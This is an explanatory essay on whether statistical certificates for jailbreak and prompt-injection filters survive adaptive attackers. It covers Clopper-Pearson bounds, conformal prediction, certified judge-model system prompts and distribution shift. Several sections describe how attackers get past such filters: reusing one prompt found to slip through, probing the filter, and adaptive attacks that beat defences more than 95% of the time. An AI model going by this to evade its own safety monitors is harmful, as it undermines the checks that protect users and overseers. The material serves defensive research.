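# Do statistical safety guarantees for AI systems hold when users choose their inputs adversarially?

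## What a distributional guarantee promises, and how users can break its premise

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper limit on how often an AI system fails, calculated from its failures on a sample of test cases. Factories use the same reasoning when they inspect a few hundred parts and then vouch for the whole batch. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now test their safeguards on hundreds or thousands of labelled prompts, count the failures, and compute a limit on the failure rate for future prompts. The result is a distributional guarantee, which holds when inputs come at random from a stated distribution. Users can break this premise because, unlike machine parts, they respond to the system. They change what they type when a chatbot refuses them, and some of them are trying to make it fail.

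### A filter with a 1% certificate

Suppose a company screens prompts to its chatbot with a filter, which either blocks each prompt or passes it on. Some prompts are attacks, meant to make the chatbot do something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as explain how to make a nerve agent. An attack that works is called a jailbreak. The filter's miss rate is the share of attack prompts it lets through, and the company holds a certificate, at 95% confidence, that this rate is at most 1%.

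Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, built filters much like this one. They gave a general-purpose language model written instructions for telling attacks from harmless text, and searched for instructions whose miss rate they could certify. Their target miss rates were looser, between 10% and 30%, at 90% confidence. Every filter they managed to certify met its target on test prompts not used to build or certify it. The prompts came from two collections of prompt injections (hostile instructions, often hidden in a document the model has to read).

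In symbols, let f(x) = 0 when the filter passes a prompt x, and f(x) = 1 when it blocks x. Let P be the distribution of attack prompts, which gives the probability that the next attack will be this one or that one. The miss rate is

R = Pr( f(x) = 0 ), for x drawn at random from P,

and the company wants R ≤ α, where the risk level α is 0.01. Nobody knows P. The company therefore collects a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training, runs the finished filter on the attacks in it, and computes an upper limit on R from the number of misses. If the limit is no higher than α, it issues the certificate.

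A filter that misses 3% of attacks may by luck catch every attack in a small calibration set. A certificate can therefore be wrong by chance, even if no user does anything unusual. The confidence level 1 − δ limits this risk. Whatever the true miss rate, the method produces a false certificate with probability at most δ, here 0.05. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) draws the same distinction for conformal prediction, a method that uses a calibration set to build prediction sets containing the right answer with a chosen probability. There, α limits the error rate on future data, and δ limits the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to an error rate above α.

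The calculation needs an assumption that links the prompts in the sample to later ones. The simplest is that every attack, before and after launch, is drawn independently from the same distribution P. A weaker assumption is exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the inputs Z₁, …, Zₙ has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are prompts that the company picks at random from a finite log without replacement, although these depend slightly on one another because no prompt can be picked twice. Exchangeability is enough for a statement about the next input, averaged over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume independent draws for the statement with 1 − δ, because under exchangeability alone the frequencies in a sample need not settle near the true ones.

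A single persistent user can break both conditions. Suppose the filter blocks a user's plain request, and the user then sends the same request in disguise, which passes. This order is much more common than the reverse, because a user whose disguised request has passed has no reason to try the plain one.

Developers can also break the link by tuning the filter on the data they use to certify it. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, study an analyst who asks k questions of a single sample and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. If the analyst chose all the questions in advance, the sample needed for a given accuracy would grow only with the logarithm of k. But earlier answers can lead the analyst to questions for which the sample happens to be unrepresentative, and the paper's method then needs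 a sample that grows roughly with the square root of k, which is close to the proven minimum. An engineer who adjusts the filter after each run on the same calibration set faces the same problem.

### On average, or for every input

The certificate concerns an average. Let B be the set of attack prompts that pass the filter. The company has evidence that B has a small probability under P:

Pr( x ∈ B ) ≤ α, for x drawn at random from P.

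A worst-case statement has another form. It names a set S of inputs, and it is true if

f(x) = 0 for no attack x in S,

which means that B and S have no member in common. No probability appears in it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term in this sense: worst-case robustness is the question whether a failing input exists within a specified neighbourhood of a natural example. For the filter, S might hold every version of one request that differs from it by at most five words, or every prompt that anybody could type.

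The average-case statement can be true while the worst-case statement fails badly. Suppose 10,000 attack prompts are in circulation, all equally likely, and the filter lets 50 of them through. Its miss rate is 0.5%, half of the 1% the certificate allows. Now somebody finds one of the 50 and sends it whenever they want something forbidden. If the filter always treats the same prompt the same way, as the filters of Jawad and colleagues do, every attempt succeeds. The filter has not changed, and R under P is still 0.5%. But if this person and their friends come to account for a share w of all attacks, the miss rate in use becomes 0.005 × (1 − w) + w, which exceeds 1% once w is above about 0.5%, or one attack in 200.

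Finding such a prompt can take very little skill. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unaltered, ordinary sample and hopes the model gets it wrong. An attacker who is allowed to keep trying samples until one causes an error can beat any system with a test error above zero. Lowering the error rate does not necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial high-dimensional dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs.

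Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, departs from the others and goes further. He argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat, and whether they carry over from one model to another, and that how much of the input space they fill is mostly irrelevant. His example is a simple recipe for altering images that most undefended models then get wrong, even though the altered images occupy zero volume in the space of all images. A random draw from a smooth distribution would never hit one of them, so a filter could have an average miss rate of exactly zero and still fail every time against someone who uses the recipe.

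More calibration data does not turn an average-case guarantee into one that holds for every input. *BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a method that steers a language model's internal states away from regions that lead to unsafe text, and states that the method has no worst-case guarantee. Safety data are finite, and there are far too many possible outputs and internal states for a boundary learned from those data to be guaranteed correct for all of them.

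Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a precise version of this limit for prediction sets that must include the right answer with probability at least 1 − α at every input value, whatever the distribution. If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact value has positive probability, a method with this guarantee can do no better than one that ignores the data and returns all possible answers with probability 1 − α and nothing otherwise. The proof modifies P by adding a tiny probability of an arbitrary input-answer pair. The sample will almost certainly not contain that pair, so the method cannot adjust for it. Because the guarantee must still hold there, the method has to allow for every answer at every input. By the same logic, a filter with a guarantee for each individual prompt, and no assumptions about prompts, would have to block nearly everything.

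As a middle course, the company can compute a separate bound for each group of inputs, such as requests about weapons or prompts in Welsh, if there are few groups and it has enough examples from each. Each bound still applies only to the average over its group, so an attacker can still pick the one phrasing that gets through.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

A guarantee about the average protects well against users who cannot target the filter's errors. Researchers in online learning, which studies algorithms that act in rounds and incur a loss after each, distinguish two kinds of adversary by whether they can respond to the algorithm. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) defines an oblivious adversary as one that fixes the whole sequence of losses in advance, or lets it depend only on outside chance, so the losses are independent of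 what the algorithm does. An adaptive adversary may choose each round's losses after seeing the history of earlier rounds. For the filter, an oblivious sender's next prompt has the same distribution whatever the filter has decided so far, while an adaptive sender's next prompt may depend on every past decision and anything else the sender has learned about the filter.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) illustrates the difference with a well-known algorithm that estimates the sum of the squares of a long list x₁, …, xₙ while storing a single number. The algorithm picks a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, for each position and keeps the running total s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ. For any list chosen before the algorithm picks its signs, the square of this total is on average the correct answer. But someone who learns the signs can give each xᵢ the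 sign sᵢ. If the list has 100 entries, each of them 1 or −1, the algorithm then returns 10,000 when the correct answer is 100. This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers only lists that do not depend on the signs.

Users can break the premise without malice. Woodruff and Zhou describe streaming platforms whose viewers skip or hide recommendations, which changes the next recommendations and so the next round of data. They also describe a network monitor that reroutes suspicious traffic, after which the attackers spread their traffic more thinly. In both cases, an algorithm designed for inputs independent of its outputs has to work on inputs those outputs have influenced.

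However, a certificate can fail even against an oblivious adversary, who may fix a damaging sequence of prompts in advance, for instance by copying a list of jailbreaks from a forum that the company never sampled. The certificate holds only if senders do not react and their prompts come from P.

Random sampling can still be useful when senders adapt. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) considered an adversary who sees the exact contents of a random sample at every step and chooses the next item to make the sample unrepresentative. They proved that the sample still represents the stream if its size grows with the logarithm of the number of subsets whose shares it has to estimate. A company that takes a large enough random sample of its live traffic can therefore estimate how often its filter has been failing, even if some senders are hostile. The estimate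 covers only traffic that has already arrived, and the next attack may look quite different.

Between the two extremes, Hu and colleagues define an adversary who remembers everything but can react only weakly. The expected loss in round t may differ by at most a small amount εₜ between any two histories, and the sum of these amounts over any stretch of rounds may be at most a constant times the square root of the stretch's length. Ordinary users who occasionally reword a prompt might stay within this limit. An attacker who finds a failing prompt and repeats it exceeds the limit, because the expected loss on their prompts jumps from about 0.01 to 1 and stays there.

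### Four kinds of user

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, which inputs the attacker may produce, and whether the game repeats. The filter's users can be grouped by the same criteria.

| User | What they see | What they may change | Tries | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who ignores the filter | Nothing that they act on | Nothing | Any number, unaffected by the filter's decisions | A reply to the prompt as written |
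| A population whose habits drift | News, new products, prompts that others share | Topics, languages and styles of attack, over months | A few each, from very many people | Many different things |
| A strategic user | The decision, or a rule of thumb about what gets blocked | Features of the prompt, at some cost | Usually few | A better decision |
| An adaptive attacker | Every response, perhaps also scores or the filter's internals | Anything, as long as the harmful request survives | As many as time, money and accounts allow | One failure |

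The certificate holds for users who don't adapt their prompts to the filter, provided that the calibration set came from the same distribution as those prompts. This includes many attackers, such as someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a web page and gives up when it fails.

A drifting user population is also oblivious, but it can still void the certificate because its prompts now come from some distribution Q instead of P. Statisticians call any such difference a distribution shift. Jawad and colleagues say that changes in the mix of attacks or in the user population can invalidate their certificates. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, point to likely causes: new jailbreaks, harmful behaviours missing from the labelled data, and inputs from fields new to the model.

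Strategic users put effort into changing an input to get a better decision. Many of them mean no harm. If a filter blocks a nurse's question about lethal doses, she will add a sentence about her ward if the answer is worth more to her than the effort of typing it. The effort required can help the defender. Gilmer and colleagues note that an imperfect malware detector may still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for malware authors to change. Most features of a prompt are easy to change, so this defence is harder to use for a chatbot.

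An adaptive attacker studies the system's responses and changes the attack until it works. This attacker differs from a strategic user partly in being able to fail hundreds of times. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who know a model's parameters and internal states, those who see only its output scores, and those who see only its final output. In its tests of two defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

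### Adversarial content and adversarial selection

Even if ingenious people wrote the calibration attacks behind the 1% certificate, the certificate does not automatically cover ingenious users. The attacks are adversarial in content, but they were not selected adversarially, because the company drew them at random and the people who wrote them did so without reference to this filter. Hostile content does not complicate the sampling, since the calculation uses only the number of misses and would be the same for spam or spelling mistakes.

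A distributional guarantee can cover some attacks too. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs. Examples include a program that wraps forbidden requests in short stories and a program tuned to fool another company's filter, provided the tuning has ended. The defender can run such a program, collect a thousand of its outputs, and certify its own filter against them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore see a large advantage for the defender whenever the attacker has to move first.

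The advantage disappears when the attacker can probe the filter before choosing prompts. Let A(f) be the distribution of prompts that an attack procedure A produces after probing the filter f. If the company trains on those prompts and replaces f with an improved filter g, the attacker's next prompts come from A(g), but the old sample came from A(f). Even if the company keeps f, the sample covers only A. Testers can run A against f many times and put a valid statistical bound on its success rate, but a real attacker may use a different procedure. Jawad and colleagues stay within this limit. They tested their filters against an attack that sends many variants of each prompt and reported the result as a diagnostic, outside the certificate.

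The attacker with one working prompt out of 10,000 is a small-scale example of this. That prompt may well have been in the calibration set, where it counted as one miss among many catches. It would have been there by chance, but the attacker uses it because the filter lets it through.

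## Certifying a filter on a fixed sample of prompts

To issue its 1% certificate, the company has to make most of its decisions before it looks at the calibration set. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the loss, a number that records how badly the filter did on one example. For the miss rate, the loss is 1 when an attack passes and 0 when the filter blocks it.
2. Split the labelled prompts at random into a part for building the filter, a calibration set, and usually a test set for a final check.
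3. Fix the candidates. The company either finishes one filter or writes down the list of versions it wants to compare.
4. Run each candidate on the calibration set and compute an upper bound on its risk, which is the average loss over future prompts.
5. Deploy a candidate whose bound is at most α. If there is none, abstain, which means issuing no certificate.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) allows the loss to be any function that is high when the system does badly, not just 0 or 1, so the company could count a recipe for a nerve agent as 1 and a tip on picking locks as 0.2. For a plain miss rate, the calculation needs only the number of attacks in the calibration set and the number the filter missed.

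### An upper bound from a count of misses

Suppose the calibration set contains m attack prompts, drawn independently from P, and the filter misses k of them. If the true miss rate is R, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. A high R makes a low count unlikely. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson turned this into an exact bound in 1934. Their upper bound U is the miss rate at which a count of k or lower would have probability β:

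Pr( Bin(m, U) ≤ k ) = β.

Any rate above U would make the observed count more surprising still. If the filter misses everything, U is 1.

For any R, the bound is too low with probability at most β. It falls below R only when the number of misses k is so small that Pr( Bin(m, R) ≤ k ) is less than β. Let k* be the largest such k. The bound is then below R only if the sample has k* or fewer misses, which has probability Pr( Bin(m, R) ≤ k* ) < β. For a single filter, the company sets β equal to δ.

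When the filter misses nothing, the equation becomes (1 − U)ᵐ = β, so

U = 1 − β^(1/m).

With 300 attack prompts and β = 0.05, U is 0.0099, or 0.99%. The company can issue its certificate, but only just, because a 1% bound requires at least 299 attacks even if the filter misses none. Harmless prompts in the calibration set do not count towards this number, and 300 rewordings of ten jailbreaks are not 300 independent draws.

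| Misses | 95% upper bound from 300 attacks | Attacks needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |

A good filter can easily fail this test. A filter that misses 0.5% of attacks catches all 300 in a sample only 22% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% still fails about one time in four. The formula assumes that the company chose m in advance, so it no longer holds if the company sees a single miss, collects 173 more prompts and tries again. If the company is ready to stop at 299, 473 or 628 attacks, whichever first gives a bound of 1%, a filter with a miss rate just above 1% is falsely certified about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

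Simpler formulas exist, but they need many more attacks to certify a low miss rate. Jawad and colleagues show that the Clopper–Pearson bound never exceeds k/m + √( ln(1/β) / 2m ), an expression based on Hoeffding's inequality. For 300 attacks and no misses, that expression gives 7.1%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 15,000 attacks without a miss.

### Setting a threshold on a score

Many filters give each prompt a suspicion score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Split conformal prediction, the simplest form of conformal prediction, can set the threshold. In the general version that Angelopoulos and colleagues present, the developer uses one part of the data to build a function s(x, y) that is large when the answer y looks wrong for the input x. The developer then computes this score for n calibration examples, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one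 in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new input contains every answer whose score is at or below that value.

If the n + 1 examples are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. It is therefore at or below the chosen value with probability ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds regardless of the underlying model's quality, though a poor model produces large sets.

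Attacks with low suspicion scores are the ones that get past the filter, so the company sorts the scores of its 300 calibration attacks and counts up from the lowest. It blocks every prompt that scores at least as high as the third lowest. Two calibration attacks fall below this threshold, and the next attack will fall below it with probability 3/301, just under 1%. With fewer than 99 calibration attacks, the rule gives no usable threshold, and the filter has to block every prompt.

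Two misses in 300 were too many for the 95% certificate, but the split conformal guarantee allows them because it averages over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. If the attacks are independent and their scores do not tie, 42% of those sets produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 1%. To bring that share below 5%, the company has to set the threshold at the lowest attack score in its sample, which means no misses in 300, as the 95% certificate also required.

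An early guarantee for free-form text used this kind of average. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) broke answers by the language model GPT-4 into separate claims, scored the model's confidence in each, and deleted the claims below a threshold set by split conformal prediction. An answer counted as correct only if every remaining claim was correct. On biographies, the share of correct answers rose from about 30% to 80%, but the filter deleted roughly half the claims. Because the experiments used only 50 questions from each of three datasets, the share of correct answers varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledged this, and warned that accuracy for one group of users could differ from the average and that a change in the inputs could void the guarantee. Later certificates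 for safety filters, including those of Jawad and colleagues, have added a confidence level to account for the chance of an unlucky calibration set, but they still apply only to a single distribution.

### Losses that vary in severity

Conformal risk control extends the threshold rule to losses anywhere between 0 and 1. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on calibration attack i when the filter's strictness is θ. The rule picks the smallest θ for which

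( ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ) + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 counts the next, unseen attack as a complete miss. With 300 attacks and α = 1%, the calibration losses can total at most 2.01, which allows two complete misses or ten misses that count 0.2 each. The expected loss on the next attack is then at most α, again averaged over calibration sets.

The rule needs each loss to stay level or fall as the filter becomes stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows why by splitting the proof into two parts. Both use a hypothetical θ, the smallest one whose average loss over all n + 1 attacks, including the next one, is at most α. First, the extra 1 makes the company's θ at least as strict as the hypothetical one, so its loss is no higher when losses never rise with strictness. Second, the next attack is exchangeable with the other n, so its expected loss under the hypothetical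 θ is at most α.

The guarantee can fail completely if losses can rise as the filter gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) constructs losses for which the rule's expected loss is arbitrarily close to the maximum. A developer can restore the guarantee by replacing each prompt's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any stricter one, but the resulting filter will be much stricter than necessary unless the original losses were nearly monotone.

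### Comparing several candidates

Sometimes the candidates have no natural order. If a developer rewrites the instructions of a judge model, a language model that decides whether to block a prompt, the new wording may catch some attacks and miss others that the old wording caught. *Learn then Test* (2021) handles this case by testing, for each candidate, the null hypothesis that its miss rate exceeds α. For a candidate with k misses, the p-value is Pr( Bin(m, α) ≤ k ), the probability of k or fewer misses if the true rate were exactly α. The p-value is small exactly when the Clopper–Pearson bound is below α.

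The more candidate filters a company tests, the more likely it is that one that misses too many attacks will pass by luck. If 20 filters each have a miss rate slightly above 1% and their misses are independent, the probability that at least one blocks all 300 attacks in a test is about 63%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of N candidates at level δ/N. The N error probabilities then add up to at most δ, so all the certificates hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the candidates tend to fail on the same prompts. The company can therefore deploy whichever certified candidate blocks the fewest harmless prompts.

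With the correction, the number of attacks needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. For 20 candidates at 95% confidence, a candidate must catch all of 597 attacks to be certified at a 1% miss rate, about twice as many as a single filter tested alone. For 2,000 candidates, it must catch all of 1,055. But the list of candidates must be complete before any of them is tested on the calibration set.

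### System prompts for a judge model

Jawad and colleagues applied Learn-then-Test to system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a judge model what to block. Many hosted models return a decision without a usable score, so the developer can only adjust the prompt's wording, not a threshold.

They used two collections of prompt injections. BIPIA consists of documents, some with hidden instructions, and Deepset consists of messages typed directly to a chatbot. They split each collection at random, using a fifth to write system prompts, three fifths for certification and a fifth for testing. The certification sets contained 903 attacks for BIPIA and 149 for Deepset. They set δ at 0.10 and α at 10%, 20% or 30%.

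The fixed-pool procedure, CPS, uses an automatic prompt optimiser to write 20 system prompts from random resamples of the training data. It computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each prompt at level 0.10/20 = 0.005, then selects the prompt that passes the most harmless examples among those that meet the target. The adaptive procedure, CRISP, starts from one simple system prompt and runs for 20 rounds. In each round, a language model may rewrite a prompt to let more harmless text through if the prompt is certified, or to catch more attacks if it is not.

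The table gives the percentage of test attacks missed, followed by the percentage of harmless test examples passed. "None" means that the procedure certified nothing.

| Judge model | Target miss rate | BIPIA, fixed pool | BIPIA, adaptive | Deepset, fixed pool | Deepset, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6 / 84 | 2 / 58 | none | 2 / 83 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 20% | 12 / 86 | 11 / 86 | 5 / 97 | 13 / 95 |
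| gpt-4o-mini | 30% | 25 / 88 | 20 / 86 | 16 / 96 | 11 / 96 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none | 1 / 78 | none | 4 / 94 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% | none | 14 / 85 | 9 / 99 | 5 / 99 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 30% | 17 / 86 | 18 / 89 | 15 / 100 | 9 / 100 |

For comparison, the simple starting prompt missed 60% of BIPIA attacks with gpt-4o-mini and 38% with gpt-5.4-mini. PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect prompt injection, missed 15% and passed 86% of harmless documents, which is close to the certified prompts' results at the 20% target. It has no certificate, but a developer could compute one in the same way, since calculating the bound requires only a count of misses.

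In four of the twelve settings, no prompt in the fixed pool could be certified. Jawad and colleagues give two possible reasons: the sample may be too small, or the optimiser may never have produced a strict enough prompt. Sample size was a serious obstacle for Deepset. With 149 attacks and a level of 0.005, a prompt can miss at most five (3.4%) and still get a 10% certificate. For BIPIA the limit is about 7.4%, so the two failures there were probably due more to the optimiser, whose ordinary output with gpt-5.4-mini missed 40% of attacks.

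CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve settings, but some of these prompts blocked many harmless documents. On BIPIA at the 10% target, its prompt for gpt-4o-mini blocked 42% of harmless documents, compared with 16% for the prompt from the fixed pool. In a separate run with gpt-5.4-mini at the 20% target, CRISP obtained a certificate after a single rewrite. The share of harmless documents that passed the filter rose from 50% after one round to 83% after ten, but did not improve over the next thirty.

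A single split of the data tests a certificate only once, so Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA split 50 times and ran CRISP on each. At the 20% target, it abstained once and met the target in the other 49 runs, with an average miss rate of 9%. At 30%, it met the target in all 50 runs, with an average miss rate of 15%. The method guarantees success in 90% of cases, so it was conservative here. But all 50 splits came from the same collection of attacks, so they test only the effect of random sampling. The certificate also covers only one query per attack.

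None of these targets is close to 1%. To be certified at 1% under the same fixed-pool rules, a prompt could miss at most one of BIPIA's 903 attacks. Deepset has too few attacks to certify any prompt at that level. Even if only one prompt were tested and it caught all 149 attacks, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.5% at 90% confidence.

### Tuning on the certification data

CRISP breaks the rule that the list of candidates must be complete in advance, because each rewrite depends on how earlier prompts did on the certification set. A Bonferroni correction for 20 or 40 candidates would therefore not be enough. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began a systematic study of how to draw valid conclusions when analysts choose later questions based on earlier answers.

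A reusable holdout deals with this by placing a program between the developer and the protected data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), developers may choose their questions however they like and have full access to the training set, but they see only deliberately noisy estimates from the holdout. CRISP uses a later design, Guess and Check, from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). It handles each new system prompt as follows.

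1. Guess: compute an upper bound on the miss rate from the training data. If this exceeds α, reject the prompt without consulting the holdout.
2. Check: otherwise compute the bound from the holdout. If the training bound is the higher of the two, release the training bound. The developer learns only that the check succeeded.
3. Round: if the check fails, release a rounded version of the holdout's miss rate plus a safety margin, and record a failure.

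The program reveals so little that one can list every possible sequence of its answers before looking at the holdout. Each sequence determines which system prompt comes next, so the sequences form a tree of candidates that is fixed in advance. Guess and Check divides δ among all the branches, so the chances of error again add up to at most δ.

The shares shrink quickly. With δ = 0.10, the first check runs at a level of about 0.037 and the twentieth at about 0.00009, even if no check has failed. At the twentieth check's level, a 1% bound requires 925 attacks without a miss, and both the training set and the holdout have to meet the target. Too many failed checks exhaust the holdout, and the search stops. Earlier reusable holdouts have a similar limit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses they can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

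A reusable holdout protects against the developer's search but not an attacker's, though both may try hundreds of variants and keep what works. The developer's search changes the filter while the distribution of attacks, P, stays the same, and the filter may end up fitting the quirks of one sample from P. Guess and Check prevents this by limiting what the developer learns about that sample. An attacker needs only the deployed filter's answers, and replaces P with a different distribution.

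### Certifying without a held-out sample

Labelled attacks are scarce, and every one in the calibration set is one fewer for training. PAC-Bayes bounds make it possible to use the same examples for both. They charge a model for its complexity, on the reasoning that a model with few adjustable parts has little room to memorise its sample. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, measured complexity as the number of bits needed to write down what a judge model had learned in fine-tuning. One of the simpler bounds they considered has the form

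R ≤ R̂ + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n ),

where R̂ is the error rate on the n training examples and L is the length of the code in bits. The idea resembles a Bonferroni correction with unequal shares. A model with an L-bit code receives a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the allowed error probability, and for a suitable code these fractions add up to at most 1 over all possible models.

The guarantee is useful only if the update can be recorded in a short code. Lamb and colleagues needed about 800,000 bits to record an ordinary fine-tuning update, even a compact one. With 792 examples, that would make the added term about 19, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. They therefore restricted the update to a handful of numbers and rounded them coarsely, which got some updates down to about 80 bits before a few small additions. For a 90-bit code, the added term is about 0.20.

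The 792 examples came from Egida, a collection of jailbreak attempts and the responses of ten openly available models. Five human annotators had labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. Using a somewhat sharper formula than the one above, Lamb and colleagues certified upper limits of 36.0% to 39.5% on the error rates of five judge models, at 95% confidence. On 196 test examples, the same judges were wrong 14% to 20% of the time. Judges with ordinary updates were wrong on only 9% to 11% of the test examples, but their certified limit was 100%.

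These figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, so they cannot be compared with the company's 1%. If half the responses are unsafe, a filter with an overall error rate of 36% could miss 72% of the unsafe ones. A held-out sample may also give a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes. On Egida, a standard held-out bound was tighter once Lamb and colleagues set aside about 10% of the examples. PAC-Bayes had its clearest advantage, of up to 27 percentage points, when the held-out share was very small.

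Lamb and colleagues state that their certificate holds only if the distribution stays fixed, though that distribution may be full of jailbreaks. Changing the model behind the chatbot, the decoding settings, the system prompt or the mix of user prompts requires a new calculation on newly labelled examples. The Egida certificate applies to the ten models as a mixture, not to any one of them.

### What has to stay fixed

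The same conditions apply to the company's filter. Its certificate describes a particular setup, and the company needs to record five parts of that setup.

- The prompt mix: the kinds of attack, their shares, and the people who send them. If the mix moves, the old bound no longer applies as it stands, though for a limited change the company may be able to calculate a looser one.
- The system prompt: the judge's instructions, word for word. If the filter reads the chatbot's replies instead of the users' prompts, the chatbot's own instructions belong here too, because they affect what the filter sees.
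- The model: the exact version of the judge and, for a filter on replies, of the chatbot. A supplier's update to a hosted model can invalidate the certificate without any action by the company.
- Decoding: the settings that turn the model's probabilities into text, and the code that turns the text into a decision. Jawad and colleagues had their judge always choose the most likely word, and they counted any unreadable reply as permission to pass.
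- The grader: the people or program that decide which prompts are attacks and which replies are harmful. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers that they labelled their own data. If a grader marks a successful attack as harmless, that miss disappears from k, and the bound comes out too low.

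## Allowing for a limited change in the mix of prompts

The company can freeze its judge's instructions, model version and decoding settings, but it can't control what users type. It can allow for drift in their prompts by setting a shift budget, a stated limit on how far, or in what ways, the mix of prompts may change. A shift budget makes the certificate weaker or the filter stricter, to a degree that depends on how the company states the limit.

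### Carrying a bound over to another distribution

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max | P(A) − Q(A) |, over all events A.

"This attack passes the filter" is one such event. Its probability under Q can therefore exceed its probability under P by at most the distance:

miss rate under Q ≤ miss rate under P + TV(P, Q).

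This holds for any filter that treats each prompt the same way before and after the change. To promise a miss rate of at most 1% while allowing for a distance of 0.5 percentage points, the company has to certify a miss rate of at most 0.5% under P. At 95% confidence, that takes 598 attacks without a miss, twice as many as before.

Suppose known families of attack make up 99% of the original mix, and the filter misses 0.5% of them. A rare family makes up the other 1%, and the filter misses half of it. The average miss rate is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.995%, so a certificate that the average is at most 1% is true. The table shows what happens if the rare family grows while the prompts within each family stay the same.

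| Rare family's share of attacks | Distance from the original mix | Actual miss rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.995% | 0.995% |
| 2% | 1 point | 1.49% | 1.995% |
| 6% | 5 points | 3.47% | 5.995% |
| 100% | 99 points | 50% | 99.995% |

When the rare family's share is 6%, the miss rate is more than three times the certified limit. The bound of about 6% is correct but loose, because it allows for the worst case, in which the filter caught every attack that disappeared and misses every attack that replaced it. If all attackers move to the rare family, the bound is almost 100%, which makes it useless. The original certificate also had hardly any slack, since the miss rate passes 1% as soon as the rare family's share exceeds 1.01%.

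Other distances can give tighter bounds. Two mixes of prompts may differ in topic, language and length without any effect on the filter's scores. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) therefore bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of scoring below each possible threshold. This is enough for a filter with a threshold because a miss is an attack that scores below it. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound allows a coverage loss of up to 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot fall by more than 1, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports a 90% guarantee for large samples.

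However, the company needs a sample of the new attacks to measure any of these distances. If it has that sample, it can instead run the filter on the sample and compute a new Clopper–Pearson bound. The transfer bound is therefore most useful in advance, when the company wants to add a margin for a change that nobody has seen yet.

### Reweighting the calibration set

The company can do better if it knows how the mix will change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to cases in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its right answer does not. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to its likelihood ratio,

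w(x) = (probability of x under Q) / (probability of x under P),

and the threshold comes from the weighted scores. The new input also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as the worst possible. After this adjustment, the calibration scores resemble a sample from Q, and the usual guarantee holds under Q.

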